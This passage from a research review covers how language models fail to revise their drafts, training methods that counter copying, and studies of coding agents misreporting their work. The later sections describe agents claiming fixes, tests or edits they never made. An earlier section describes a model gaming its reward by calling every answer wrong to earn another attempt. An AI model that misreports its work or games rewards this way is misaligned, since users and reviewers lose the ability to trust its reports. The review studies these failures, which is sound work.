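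Cheng and colleagues also trained this model to start afresh whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 problems, but it made less use of correct drafts. They suggest that attention predisposes models to reuse the draft's reasoning. This is plausible given the work on induction heads, but they did not examine those heads.

### Removing or summarising earlier replies

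If seeing its earlier answers makes a model's later ones worse, removing them from the conversation should sometimes help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this with four models, including GPT-5.2, on 350 real conversations. They varied the history by keeping all of it, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, keeping only the last exchange, keeping only the user's messages, or deleting everything before the current message. GPT-5 then compared each response based on an altered history with the one based on the full history.

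Three of the four models gave answers of about the same quality or better when they saw a summary or only the last exchange instead of the full history, and all four stayed on topic about as well or better. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. These results are not specific to revision, since many of the messages were new requests. About 36% of follow-up messages could be answered without any history.

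The summaries also made responses about 25% shorter, because models with their full replies in view tended to repeat earlier material. In one conversation, a user had asked for code that used UMAP, a method for displaying complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out, but when the reply was included, it carried over a UMAP setting that caused a bug.

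Huang and colleagues call this *context pollution*. A model annotator found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations. The most common type was "intent override", where the response followed the content or structure of an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. This category includes failures to act on a correction, but it covers more than unchanged resubmissions and cosmetic edits.

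To test whether conversation length caused the errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the responses again. The errors disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is strong evidence against length as the cause, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed the result, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed.

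The same researchers also used 103 mathematics problems whose details the user revealed one message at a time. Removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy that models lose in such conversations. In one case, a flawed argument in an early reply had led the model to declare the problem impossible.

When the user wants a revision, the model often needs the draft. One user in the study asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working". A model can't act on this without the earlier list of references. Replacing a long document with a one-sentence summary would also lose the passages that should stay unchanged.

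### Editing the draft directly

Another way to reduce an error's influence is to correct it in the draft itself. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with ordinary feedback in a new message. In the in-place method, the user corrects the mistaken sentence in the model's reply and deletes the text that depends on it. The model then continues from the correction.

In the drug example, an ordinary critique would leave "reduced deaths by 40%" in the conversation and add a message with the right figure. With in-place feedback, the user changes the draft to "reduced deaths by 14%" and lets the model write the rest. The wrong figure is gone, so any tendency the model has to stay consistent with earlier text now favours the right one.

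The researchers tested three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, over ten rounds of feedback. GPT-5 mini acted as the user and was given the reference solution. It found the earliest serious error and either described the correction (ordinary feedback) or inserted it into the model's answer (in-place feedback). In-place feedback gave higher accuracy for every model on mathematics, general knowledge and science questions. Gemma's accuracy on the science questions reached 53%, almost twice as high as with ordinary feedback. In-place feedback also used 79.1% fewer tokens overall, because the model did not have to rewrite its whole answer or reread a growing conversation.

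Logic puzzles allowed a closer look. The model had to fill in a grid, such as which person lives in which house, and a program told it the correct value for up to two or four wrong cells per round. Choi and colleagues then calculated

feedback acceptance ratio = flagged cells corrected in the next answer / all flagged cells

With ordinary feedback, the acceptance ratio fell between the fifth and ninth rounds, even though the feedback stated the correct values. The models also became less likely to change correct cells, so they were settling on their answers whether right or wrong. Compared with ordinary feedback, in-place feedback kept the acceptance ratio higher in later rounds, but the ratio was sometimes lower in early rounds.

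To test whether a long history of failed attempts explained the decline, the researchers removed all of it except the latest draft and the feedback on it. The models still did worse than with in-place feedback. Starting a new chat and pasting in the last answer, which keeps the faulty draft in the context, is therefore not a full remedy, at least for models of this size.

The comparison measures more than anchoring, because in-place feedback puts part of the repair into the text, where the model can't ignore it. In-place feedback also requires a user who can find and fix the error. For such a user, editing the draft may be more reliable than describing the edit.

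### Errors presented as someone else's

Kumaran and colleagues' authorship test suggests that a model might correct an error more readily if the error appears to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. For the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", the error was "The answer is 3". The model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when its own reply began with the mistake, it stopped there.

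Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, answered simple questions correctly 90.6% of the time when the error came from the user and 46.2% when the error was in its own reply, a blind spot of 0.49. The average blind spot across 14 models without extended reasoning was 0.645. Models trained to reason at length had a small or negative blind spot.

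Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct many of the errors they had otherwise left alone. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that differed between errors in user messages and errors in the model's own replies. Shifting it towards the pattern for user messages made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work had not formally explained why producing a token makes a model less likely to detect an error in it.

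Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, and many were obvious, so it does not measure the share of errors that models overlook in normal use. When he collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The rest may have been beyond their knowledge, so presenting a model's errors as the user's would help with only a modest share of real mistakes.

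The design also changes more than whose error it appears to be. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when the error is in the model's own reply, the model has to continue that reply. Tsui therefore draws a conclusion only about the role in which the error appears, and does not claim that models recognise their own work. The experiment also involved no critique. In an ordinary revision, the user has just objected to an earlier reply, so the model already has a new turn and a reason to check.

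The apparent author may matter less for a long draft than it did for a single-letter answer. The wrong solutions in *Contextual Drag* came mostly from other models, and the prompt asked the model to check each one, yet the new solutions still followed them. This is possibly because a full solution contains steps that a model can adopt even after rejecting the conclusion, whereas a letter from an unreliable source contains nothing else of use. Researchers could test whether the apparent author matters for long drafts by giving a model the same draft and critique twice, with the draft presented once as its own work and once as another model's.

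## How training can teach a model to leave its draft alone

A model may stay close to its draft because the draft is in view, but training can also reward copying. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. If the score depends only on whether the revised answer is correct, a model that revises badly can raise its score by leaving the draft unchanged.

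### When copying scores best

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, without further training, check its answers to mathematics problems. It corrected 4.6% of the answers and spoiled 15.8%, so its accuracy fell by 11.2 points. With a reward of 1 for a correct second answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model would have averaged 0.526 per problem by copying every first answer, compared with 0.414 by revising.

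A model could do better still by revising only the drafts that are probably wrong. Let *w* be the probability that a draft is wrong, *f* the chance that revision fixes a wrong draft, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Revising instead of copying changes the expected reward by

w × f − (1 − w) × b

This is positive only if *w* exceeds b / (b + f). For Gemini 1.5 Flash, *f* was about 0.10 and *b* about 0.30, so revision was worthwhile only for drafts with at least a 76% chance of being wrong. (The calculation assumes that all wrong drafts are equally easy to fix and all right ones equally easy to break.) Only 47% of its drafts were wrong, so without a good way to identify them, the model was better off leaving every draft unchanged.

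### Fine-tuning on examples of correction

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tried to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself by fine-tuning it on its own answers. They collected pairs of first and second answers from the model and built two training sets. *STaR*, an existing method that trains a model on its own successes, kept only the pairs in which a wrong answer became a right one. *Pair-SFT* matched wrong answers with separately produced right answers to the same problem. The researchers then made another version of each set that added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to spoil correct work.

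| Training set | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest failure is in the last row, where the model was right on 55.0% of the problems before and after revision and neither repaired nor spoiled a single answer. It could still have swapped some wrong answers for other wrong ones, but Kumar and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs had made it too reluctant to change anything. Adding such pairs did help the STaR model, which had spoiled more answers than the untrained model when it was trained only on examples where the draft was wrong.

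The edit distance ratios support the same conclusion. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its drafts, whereas the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all. But the plain STaR model can't have copied every draft, because its answers switched between right and wrong on a quarter of the problems, which can happen with only a very small edit.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes of these poor results. One is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then changes little or nothing. The other is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the errors in the training set and those the model makes later. Fine-tuning changes the model's first answers, so the model practises on mistakes it no longer makes.

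The mismatch showed up during training, when the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. In the paper's coding experiments with Gemini 1.0 Pro, Pair-SFT raised the share of PaLM 2's faulty programs that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the same fine-tuned model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

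### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model always trains on its current answers, but it does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

A model can earn the same reward on the training problems in two ways. It can learn to correct its drafts, or it can learn to get the problems right the first time and copy the result. Only a model that has learned to correct its drafts can fix a wrong one on a new problem, but the reward doesn't favour learning to do so.

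Collapse also tends to sustain itself, because a model that rarely changes its answer produces few successful corrections to learn from. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give a formula that helps to show this. Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average of a group of *N* answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. When each answer is right with probability *p*, the chance of this is

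pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

Song and colleagues were concerned with feedback so helpful that nearly every revision succeeds, but the formula also applies when nearly every revision fails. With eight revisions per group and a 5% chance of success for each, the model learns nothing from about two thirds of the groups. If all eight are copies of one wrong draft, they all fail and the model learns nothing from that group.

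### SCoRe: two stages and a bonus for progress

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is called SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning. Its first stage trains the second answer while holding the first one still:

maximise r₂ − β₂ × KL₁

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. KL₁, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's first answers have moved from the original model's. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty that keeps the whole model close to its starting point. The model therefore can't gain much by improving its first answer and copying it, and has to find revisions that differ from the draft.

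The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

maximise r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁) − β₁ × (KL₁ + KL₂)

The researchers set α to 10. The next table shows what the second answer earns, leaving out the small KL penalty.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |
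| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model has drafted answers to 100 problems, and 60 of them are right. Copying every draft earns a reward of 60, with or without the bonus. If revising would repair 6 answers and spoil 2, it would earn 64 without the bonus and 104 with it. The bonus therefore increases the advantage of revising over copying from 4 to 44.

The bonus also multiplies a net loss by 11. When the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash revised, it had a net loss of 11.2 correct answers per 100, so with the bonus its total reward would have been about 123 lower per 100 answers than that of a model that copied its drafts. The bonus can therefore encourage correction only once revisions do more good than harm, which helps explain why the first stage has to come before it.

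A reward for progress could also encourage a model to write bad drafts and then repair them. SCoRe limits this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so the bonus for progress reinforces the revision and not the draft.

| Task and model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
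| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Code (HumanEval), untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Code (HumanEval), SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so SCoRe mainly taught the model when to leave its draft alone. The trained model still got 34.2% of the problems wrong both before and after revising. In code, however, most of the improvement came from additional repairs.

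Both parts of the method contributed. In mathematics, revision added 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained only on single answers gave slightly more accurate first answers (61.8%) but lost 2.4 points when it revised. The researchers trained SCoRe to revise once, and further rounds of revision raised accuracy only slightly before it levelled off.

### Small models that copy from the start

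SCoRe's first stage needs a model that already changes its drafts sometimes. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B hardly ever did. On coding tasks where the second answer was wrong, 93% of Qwen's revisions were near-copies of the draft, with an edit distance ratio of 0.05 or less, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These figures were measured before any training in revision, so the training methods described here did not cause Qwen's copying.

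When the researchers applied SCoRe's first stage to this model, the reward fell to zero. They suggest that the penalty for changing the first answer caused this. If the second answer is nearly identical to the first, the penalty also discourages changes to the second, while the reward encourages them.

To test this, they first fine-tuned Qwen on pairs of its own first answers and Gemini's second answers, so that it learned to write something different on the second attempt. After this fine-tuning, training remained stable even under a strong penalty. It also remained stable without the fine-tuning when they removed the penalty on the first answer.

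Their remedy, CoCoS, drops that penalty and gives both answers one shared reward:

R = (r₂ − r₁) + γ × r₁

The rewards r₁ and r₂ are the shares of unit tests that each program passes, so a partial repair receives partial reward. The factor γ determines how much a good draft is worth. After training, Qwen repaired 20% of its wrong drafts and broke 4% of its right ones. The table uses those rates to calculate the average reward for each kind of draft, treating every program as either right or wrong.

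| γ | Average reward after a right draft | Average reward after a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

With γ at 0, a wrong draft earns more reward than a right one, and Cho and colleagues found that the model's drafts often got worse during training. With γ at 1, the reward depends only on the second answer, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model did not learn to correct itself. They chose 0.5, which gives some reward for keeping a right answer (0.5) but more for repairing a wrong one (1).

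On the MBPP coding tasks, the Qwen model trained with CoCoS improved from 45.0% on its first answer to 54.2% on its second. It fixed wrong answers on 11.0% of the tasks and broke correct ones on 1.8%. A version that trained only the second answer gained 2.2 points. On HumanEval, which was not part of the training, the CoCoS model gained 3.0 points, which means that much of the skill did not transfer to new tasks.

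Rewarding partial repairs also helped. With an all-or-nothing reward, the second answer scored 51.2% on MBPP instead of 54.2%, and revisions failed more of the tests that the draft had passed.

### Revising only after finding an error

Another way to avoid collapse is to stop asking for a revision every time. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge its own answer first and to write a second one only if it finds an error. It rewards the judgement and the answers separately. When rewards for later answers also counted towards the judgement, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that gave it another attempt.

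The PAG paper measured collapse directly, as the share of second answers that differ from the first. Under ordinary two-turn training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this share fell quickly. The paper's own version of SCoRe slowed the fall but did not stop it, while PAG kept the share high. Part of PAG's advantage may come from selection, since the model revises only answers it has already judged wrong.

Accuracy alone would not have shown most of this. On 500 mathematics problems, the second answer was right 64.0% of the time after ordinary two-turn training and 63.9% after SCoRe, although the SCoRe model changed its answers more often. PAG raised accuracy by three points, from 62.2% on the first answer to 65.2% on the second. The model rejected 65.8% of its wrong first answers and 8.8% of its right ones, so it revised about 30% of its drafts.

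*MM-ReCoder* (2026), a method for models that write the code for charts, addresses the problem by changing how it samples answers. It begins by generating one draft per task and then several revisions of that draft. Because the revisions share a starting point, the differences in their scores, which provide the training signal, come entirely from the changes they make.

### Repetition after training on single answers

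Training that involves no revisions can also make a model repeat itself. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer mathematics problems in one attempt. They then gave it up to five attempts at each problem, asking it to try again after each failure. On about 70% of the problems it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

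They also compared published models before and after this kind of training. The share of distinct answers fell in every case, though the size of the drop varied by method and model.

| Training method | Model size (parameters) | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |
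| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few answers, and the chance that two independent attempts agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two attempts agree 82% of the time, even when the second is not anchored to the first.

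Their remedy is to include the retries in training. The model gets up to five attempts with "try again" after each failure, earns less for a later success, and pays a penalty for repetition:

penalty = λ × (1 − distinct answers / attempts)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty for repetition. Five identical answers incur a penalty of 0.8λ, and five different ones incur none, even if all five are wrong. Because the penalty encourages change even when the new answer is no better, the separate reward for a correct answer is needed to make the change useful. With both in place, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, and the 3-billion-parameter model solved 88.5% of the problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after training on single answers.

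### Training with written critiques

A written critique gives the model a reason to change its draft and often shows how. Klissarov and colleagues used such critiques in training, through dialogues between a student model and a teacher that knows the solution. The student's reward is 1 if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise. Since the teacher steps in only after a wrong answer, the student can never earn a reward by repeating that answer.

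Klissarov and colleagues trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in the same way. Its first answers were about as good as those of models trained on single answers, but its lead grew with each round of feedback. This suggests that it revised better, though it doesn't measure revision directly. They also write that untrained models tend to repeat their initial answers, but they support this with example conversations rather than a count.

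The training also helped on tasks without a teacher. Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained only on mathematics dialogues, improved on eight of ten other multi-turn tasks, and its average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7. But although the model had become better at using mathematical hints, its score on a code-editing benchmark fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

Song and colleagues point out that a model trained with critiques won't necessarily use them. Rewarding the final answer would work just as well if meaningless text replaced the critiques, so a model could learn to ignore them. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from a much larger model and compared these with a bare statement of whether the answer was right or wrong. Accuracy after revision was higher with the written critiques, which suggests that the model used their content.

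Their main goal, however, was to improve the model's first answer, because users often have no critique to offer. One of their methods takes the revision the model wrote after a critique and trains the model to produce it directly from the original question. On a set of logic puzzles, this raised first-answer accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 35.2% for ordinary two-turn training with the same kind of critiques.

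*Critique-GRPO*, the method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues that penalises incorrect revisions, has a similar goal. During training, the model revises only when all of its first answers to a question are wrong. The method then adjusts the probability of each revision given only the question, not the draft or critique. The final tests measure the accuracy of first answers, so they show what the model learned from revisions but not whether it became better at revising.

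Other methods train only the critic, not the reviser. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique by how much the resulting revision improves on the draft. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a separate critic both to recognise wrong answers and to give helpful feedback. These methods can produce critiques that the reviser is more likely to act on, but they do not reduce its underlying tendency to leave drafts unchanged.

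The methods that train a model's own answers differ in how directly they measure change:

| Study | Prompt for the revision during training | Main evidence about revision |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Request to correct any error | Edit distance, share of answers changed, transition rates |
| Cho and colleagues | Request to correct the code | Edit distance before training, transition rates |
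| Jiang, Xiong and colleagues | The model's own judgement | Share of answers changed, accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | "Try again" | Number of distinct answers, success within five attempts |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Written critique | Accuracy over several turns, example conversations |
| Song and colleagues | Written critique | Accuracy and quality scores, example conversations |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Written critique | Share of valid revisions before training, first-answer accuracy |

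Most studies that count how often models change their drafts provide no outside critique, and most that provide written critiques report accuracy instead. It is therefore unclear how much training on critiques reduces unchanged resubmissions, rather than making the changes models do make more successful. None of these measures covers the message that accompanies a revision, so they also can't show whether training affects false claims of repair.

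### What carries over to revision after a critique

The argument that copying scores best depends on the model not knowing whether its draft is wrong. An accurate critique removes that uncertainty, so *w* in the formula above becomes 1 and any chance of a repair makes revising better than copying. A specific critique should also raise *f*, the chance that the revision succeeds. If it raised *f* from 0.10 to 0.50 and left *b* at 0.30, revising would be better than copying for any draft with more than a 38% chance of being wrong, so the model could benefit from following even a fairly unreliable critic.

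A model that has learned to copy its draft can keep doing so in a conversation where copying no longer helps. Liu and colleagues told models after every attempt that their answer had failed, yet most of the unsuccessful runs still consisted of one answer repeated five times. The feedback, "Try again", didn't identify the error, though, and the same models might have changed their answers if it had.

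Training only on failed drafts carries the opposite risk, because a student whose teacher objects only to wrong answers gets no practice in defending right ones. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy. SCoRe and CoCoS penalise changing a right answer to a wrong one, but their models never have to decide whether a critic is mistaken. On scientific questions, *ReCrit* rewards the model for keeping right answers under criticism as well as for correcting wrong ones.

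## Claimed fixes in real software projects

Unlike the training studies, public software projects preserve both the changes models made and what the models claimed about them. A pull request keeps the agent's description next to the diff, and some developers publish their whole conversations with agents. Most of these records are of first attempts rather than revisions after a critique, so they cover false claims about changes in general, including false claims of a fix.

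### Scoring 23,247 pull requests

In January 2026, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* reported on 23,247 pull requests by five agents: GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin. All were in popular public projects, and the projects had already merged (accepted) or rejected them. The researchers gave each one a score between 0 and 1 for how well its title and description fitted the diff:

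score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

- **Scope:** whether the length of the description is in proportion to the amount of changed code.
- **File type:** whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, really changed.
- **Task type:** whether its wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature".

File type has the largest weight because it is the easiest of the three to verify. If a description mentions new tests but the diff contains no test files, the description does not match the diff.

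To choose a cutoff score, two researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They agreed closely (kappa 0.892). A cutoff of 0.61 worked best for finding clearly misaligned pull requests, and 406 of the 23,247 pull requests (1.7%) scored below it.

The formula limits what the score can detect. A description that fails completely on file type but is otherwise perfect scores 0.6, just below the cutoff, while one that fails completely on only scope or task type scores 0.7 and passes. A false claim about a particular function may not lower the score at all. For example, if an agent reports that it corrected a date calculation but only renamed a variable in the right file, the file type is still right, the wording suits a bug fix, and the description and diff are both short.

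The hand labels confirm that the score misses many misaligned pull requests. Its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548. These figures fit only one set of counts: the researchers judged 42 of the 600 pull requests misaligned, and the score flagged 31, including 23 of those 42. The other 19 misaligned pull requests made up 3.3% of the 569 that the score passed. If the same share held for all the pull requests that passed, about 4.6% of the full set would be misaligned instead of 1.7%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the range of scores, agents and tasks rather than to represent the full set.

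Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. These made up 8.7% of its pull requests, compared with 4.5% for Cursor and less than 1% for each of the other three agents. Claude Code's rate is based on only 220 pull requests, two of which were flagged.

### Changes that the agent never made

The researchers then labelled most of the remaining flagged pull requests by hand, which brought the total to 974. They found 432 to be partly or wholly misaligned and sorted these into eight types. The three most common were:

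| Type | Share of the 432 cases | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom changes | 45.4% | The description claims changes that are not in the diff |
| Scope understated | 22.0% | The description leaves out significant changes |
| Placeholder or incomplete | 18.8% | The description is generic or boilerplate text |

The 45.4% is a share of cases already known to be misaligned, about 196 in number, not of all pull requests. Only this type resembles a false fix claim, since an agent that understates its work has done more than it reported. The mix of types also depends on how the researchers found the cases, because a score based on missing files will tend to pick out descriptions of changes that are missing from the code.

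Some phantom changes probably come from unfinished work, when an agent describes its plan and then stops. A reader may mistake the plan for a report of completed work, but the missing work is easier to spot than a false claim attached to a real edit. The researchers advise users to verify that an agent has committed its changes, and reviewers to look for an empty diff and for phrases such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it".

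Copilot's results fit this explanation. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of its misaligned cases, and projects merged only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests, as would be expected if many were abandoned attempts. But the paper does not report how many phantom changes had an empty diff, so how much these contributed to the 45.4% is unknown.

Across all five agents, projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers would also reject a pull request whose code was missing or unfinished, so the difference doesn't show that they noticed the false descriptions.

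### Why similar content can hide a missing change

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* used a version of the same collection of pull requests and came to a more favourable conclusion. It compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts about similar subjects tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. If **a** is the vector for the description and **b** the vector for the diff, their similarity is

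cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With the embedding model CodeBERT, the average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. With a second model, GraphCodeBERT, the averages were 0.825 and 0.782. The descriptions and diffs had few words in common, so these scores reflect related content rather than copied wording.

A description can be highly similar to a diff and still make a false claim. If it lists five changes to a login page and the agent made only four of them, it is still about the login page. Before computing the vectors, the researchers also removed the plus and minus signs that mark added and deleted lines. A diff that adds a permission check therefore looks the same as one that deletes it, and the description "adds a permission check" would be equally similar to both.

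The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. Even the least similar of the agents' descriptions scored 0.72 with CodeBERT, and the study did not score mismatched pairs, such as a description and the diff from another pull request, so it is unclear whether 0.936 is high. The study also favoured accurate descriptions by including only merged pull requests with a non-empty diff. This excluded every empty submission and would have excluded most of the 406 flagged pull requests, since projects had rejected nearly three quarters of them.

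The researchers behind the 1.7% figure tested similarity directly as a detector, using a different embedding model. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The embedding model's F1 was 0.150, compared with 0.630 for their own score. It found 33 of the 42 misaligned pull requests, more than their score did, but it flagged about 398 of the 600, so only one flag in twelve was correct. These false alarms caused the low F1. A stricter cutoff would reduce them but miss more misaligned descriptions, because similarity does not separate accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones well.

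### Objections in developers' conversations

A pull request doesn't show the conversation that led to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, published in May 2026, analysed 20,574 conversations between developers and coding agents from 1,639 projects. A model searched them for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed episodes without enough evidence. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

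In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, the agent misreported its own work. Typically it claimed that a feature, test or deployment had succeeded, but the developer's next message showed otherwise. Only violations of the developer's explicit instructions (38.33%) and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of conversations, many of which contain no objection.

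The count leaves out false reports that developers didn't notice, or noticed and fixed without comment. It may also miss many edits that agents reported but never made. Some published conversations include the agent's messages but no record of its file changes, so the second pass rejected claims of inaction based only on the messages. This was the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 35.68% of the 13,778 rejected episodes, or about 4,900. These episodes also include other kinds of inaction, and in some of them the agent had probably done the work but the conversation didn't show it.

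Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting grew as a share of all episodes, but episodes per developer message fell, so the larger share doesn't imply that false reports became more frequent. The increase in share may also reflect a change in the tools developers used. Misreporting was more common when they worked with agents on the command line (26.66%) than in a code editor (20.36%), and there were more command-line conversations in later months. The share still rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

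### What admitted false reports get wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* followed in November 2026. It covers cases of misreporting from the earlier analysis in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. The researchers compared each disputed claim with the record of the agent's actions and were able to classify 339. A claim can belong to more than one category.

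| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent had pushed its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A rise from 6 to 14 pending tasks, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A named audio component as the cause of silence, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on that PR", which the project had merged before the fix existed |

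In many of the cases of overstated success, the agent had done real work. For example, one user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and assured the user that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

When the user objected, the agent re-examined the routine, which split a file of database commands into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk in this file did, so the routine discarded them all and created no tables.

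The agent claimed that it had added the calls and that the tables would exist. The diff supports the first claim. The second is about what the program does, so a reviewer would have to run a test or read the routine carefully to discover that it is false.

In another case, the agent made only part of the edit it reported. It had created a tooltip, a small box of explanatory text, and reported that it had updated seven places in the program to show it. One was a button on a chart. The agent had imported the tooltip component into the chart's file and added the explanatory text, but had never placed the tooltip on the button. A search of that file for the component's name would have found the import and seemed to confirm the report. Only the button's code shows that the tooltip is missing.

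Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misreported whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what the action had changed. This is far below the 45.4% for phantom changes in pull requests, but the categories do not correspond exactly. Another 110 claims overstated how complete the work was, and some of those also involved missing edits. In one, an agent reported that "All changes are in place" for a new drop-down menu. It had changed one form, but the separate controls on the page the user was asking about were still plain text boxes.

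The kinds of cases found also depend on how the researchers looked for them. Users tend to notice a feature that doesn't work, whereas a score based on file types detects files that did not change. Because every case required an admission, the percentages are weak evidence about false claims that agents defended or users never questioned.

### How many reports contain a false or unsupported claim

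The same researchers also studied reports whether or not anyone had challenged them. They drew 500 conversations at random and took one work report from each where possible. After they excluded reports outside the study's scope, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and the record of the agent's commands and edits, and another verified the labels.

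The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. For example, if an agent tests only a plugin and then assures the user that the full program will start, the claim is unfaithful even if the program does start. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

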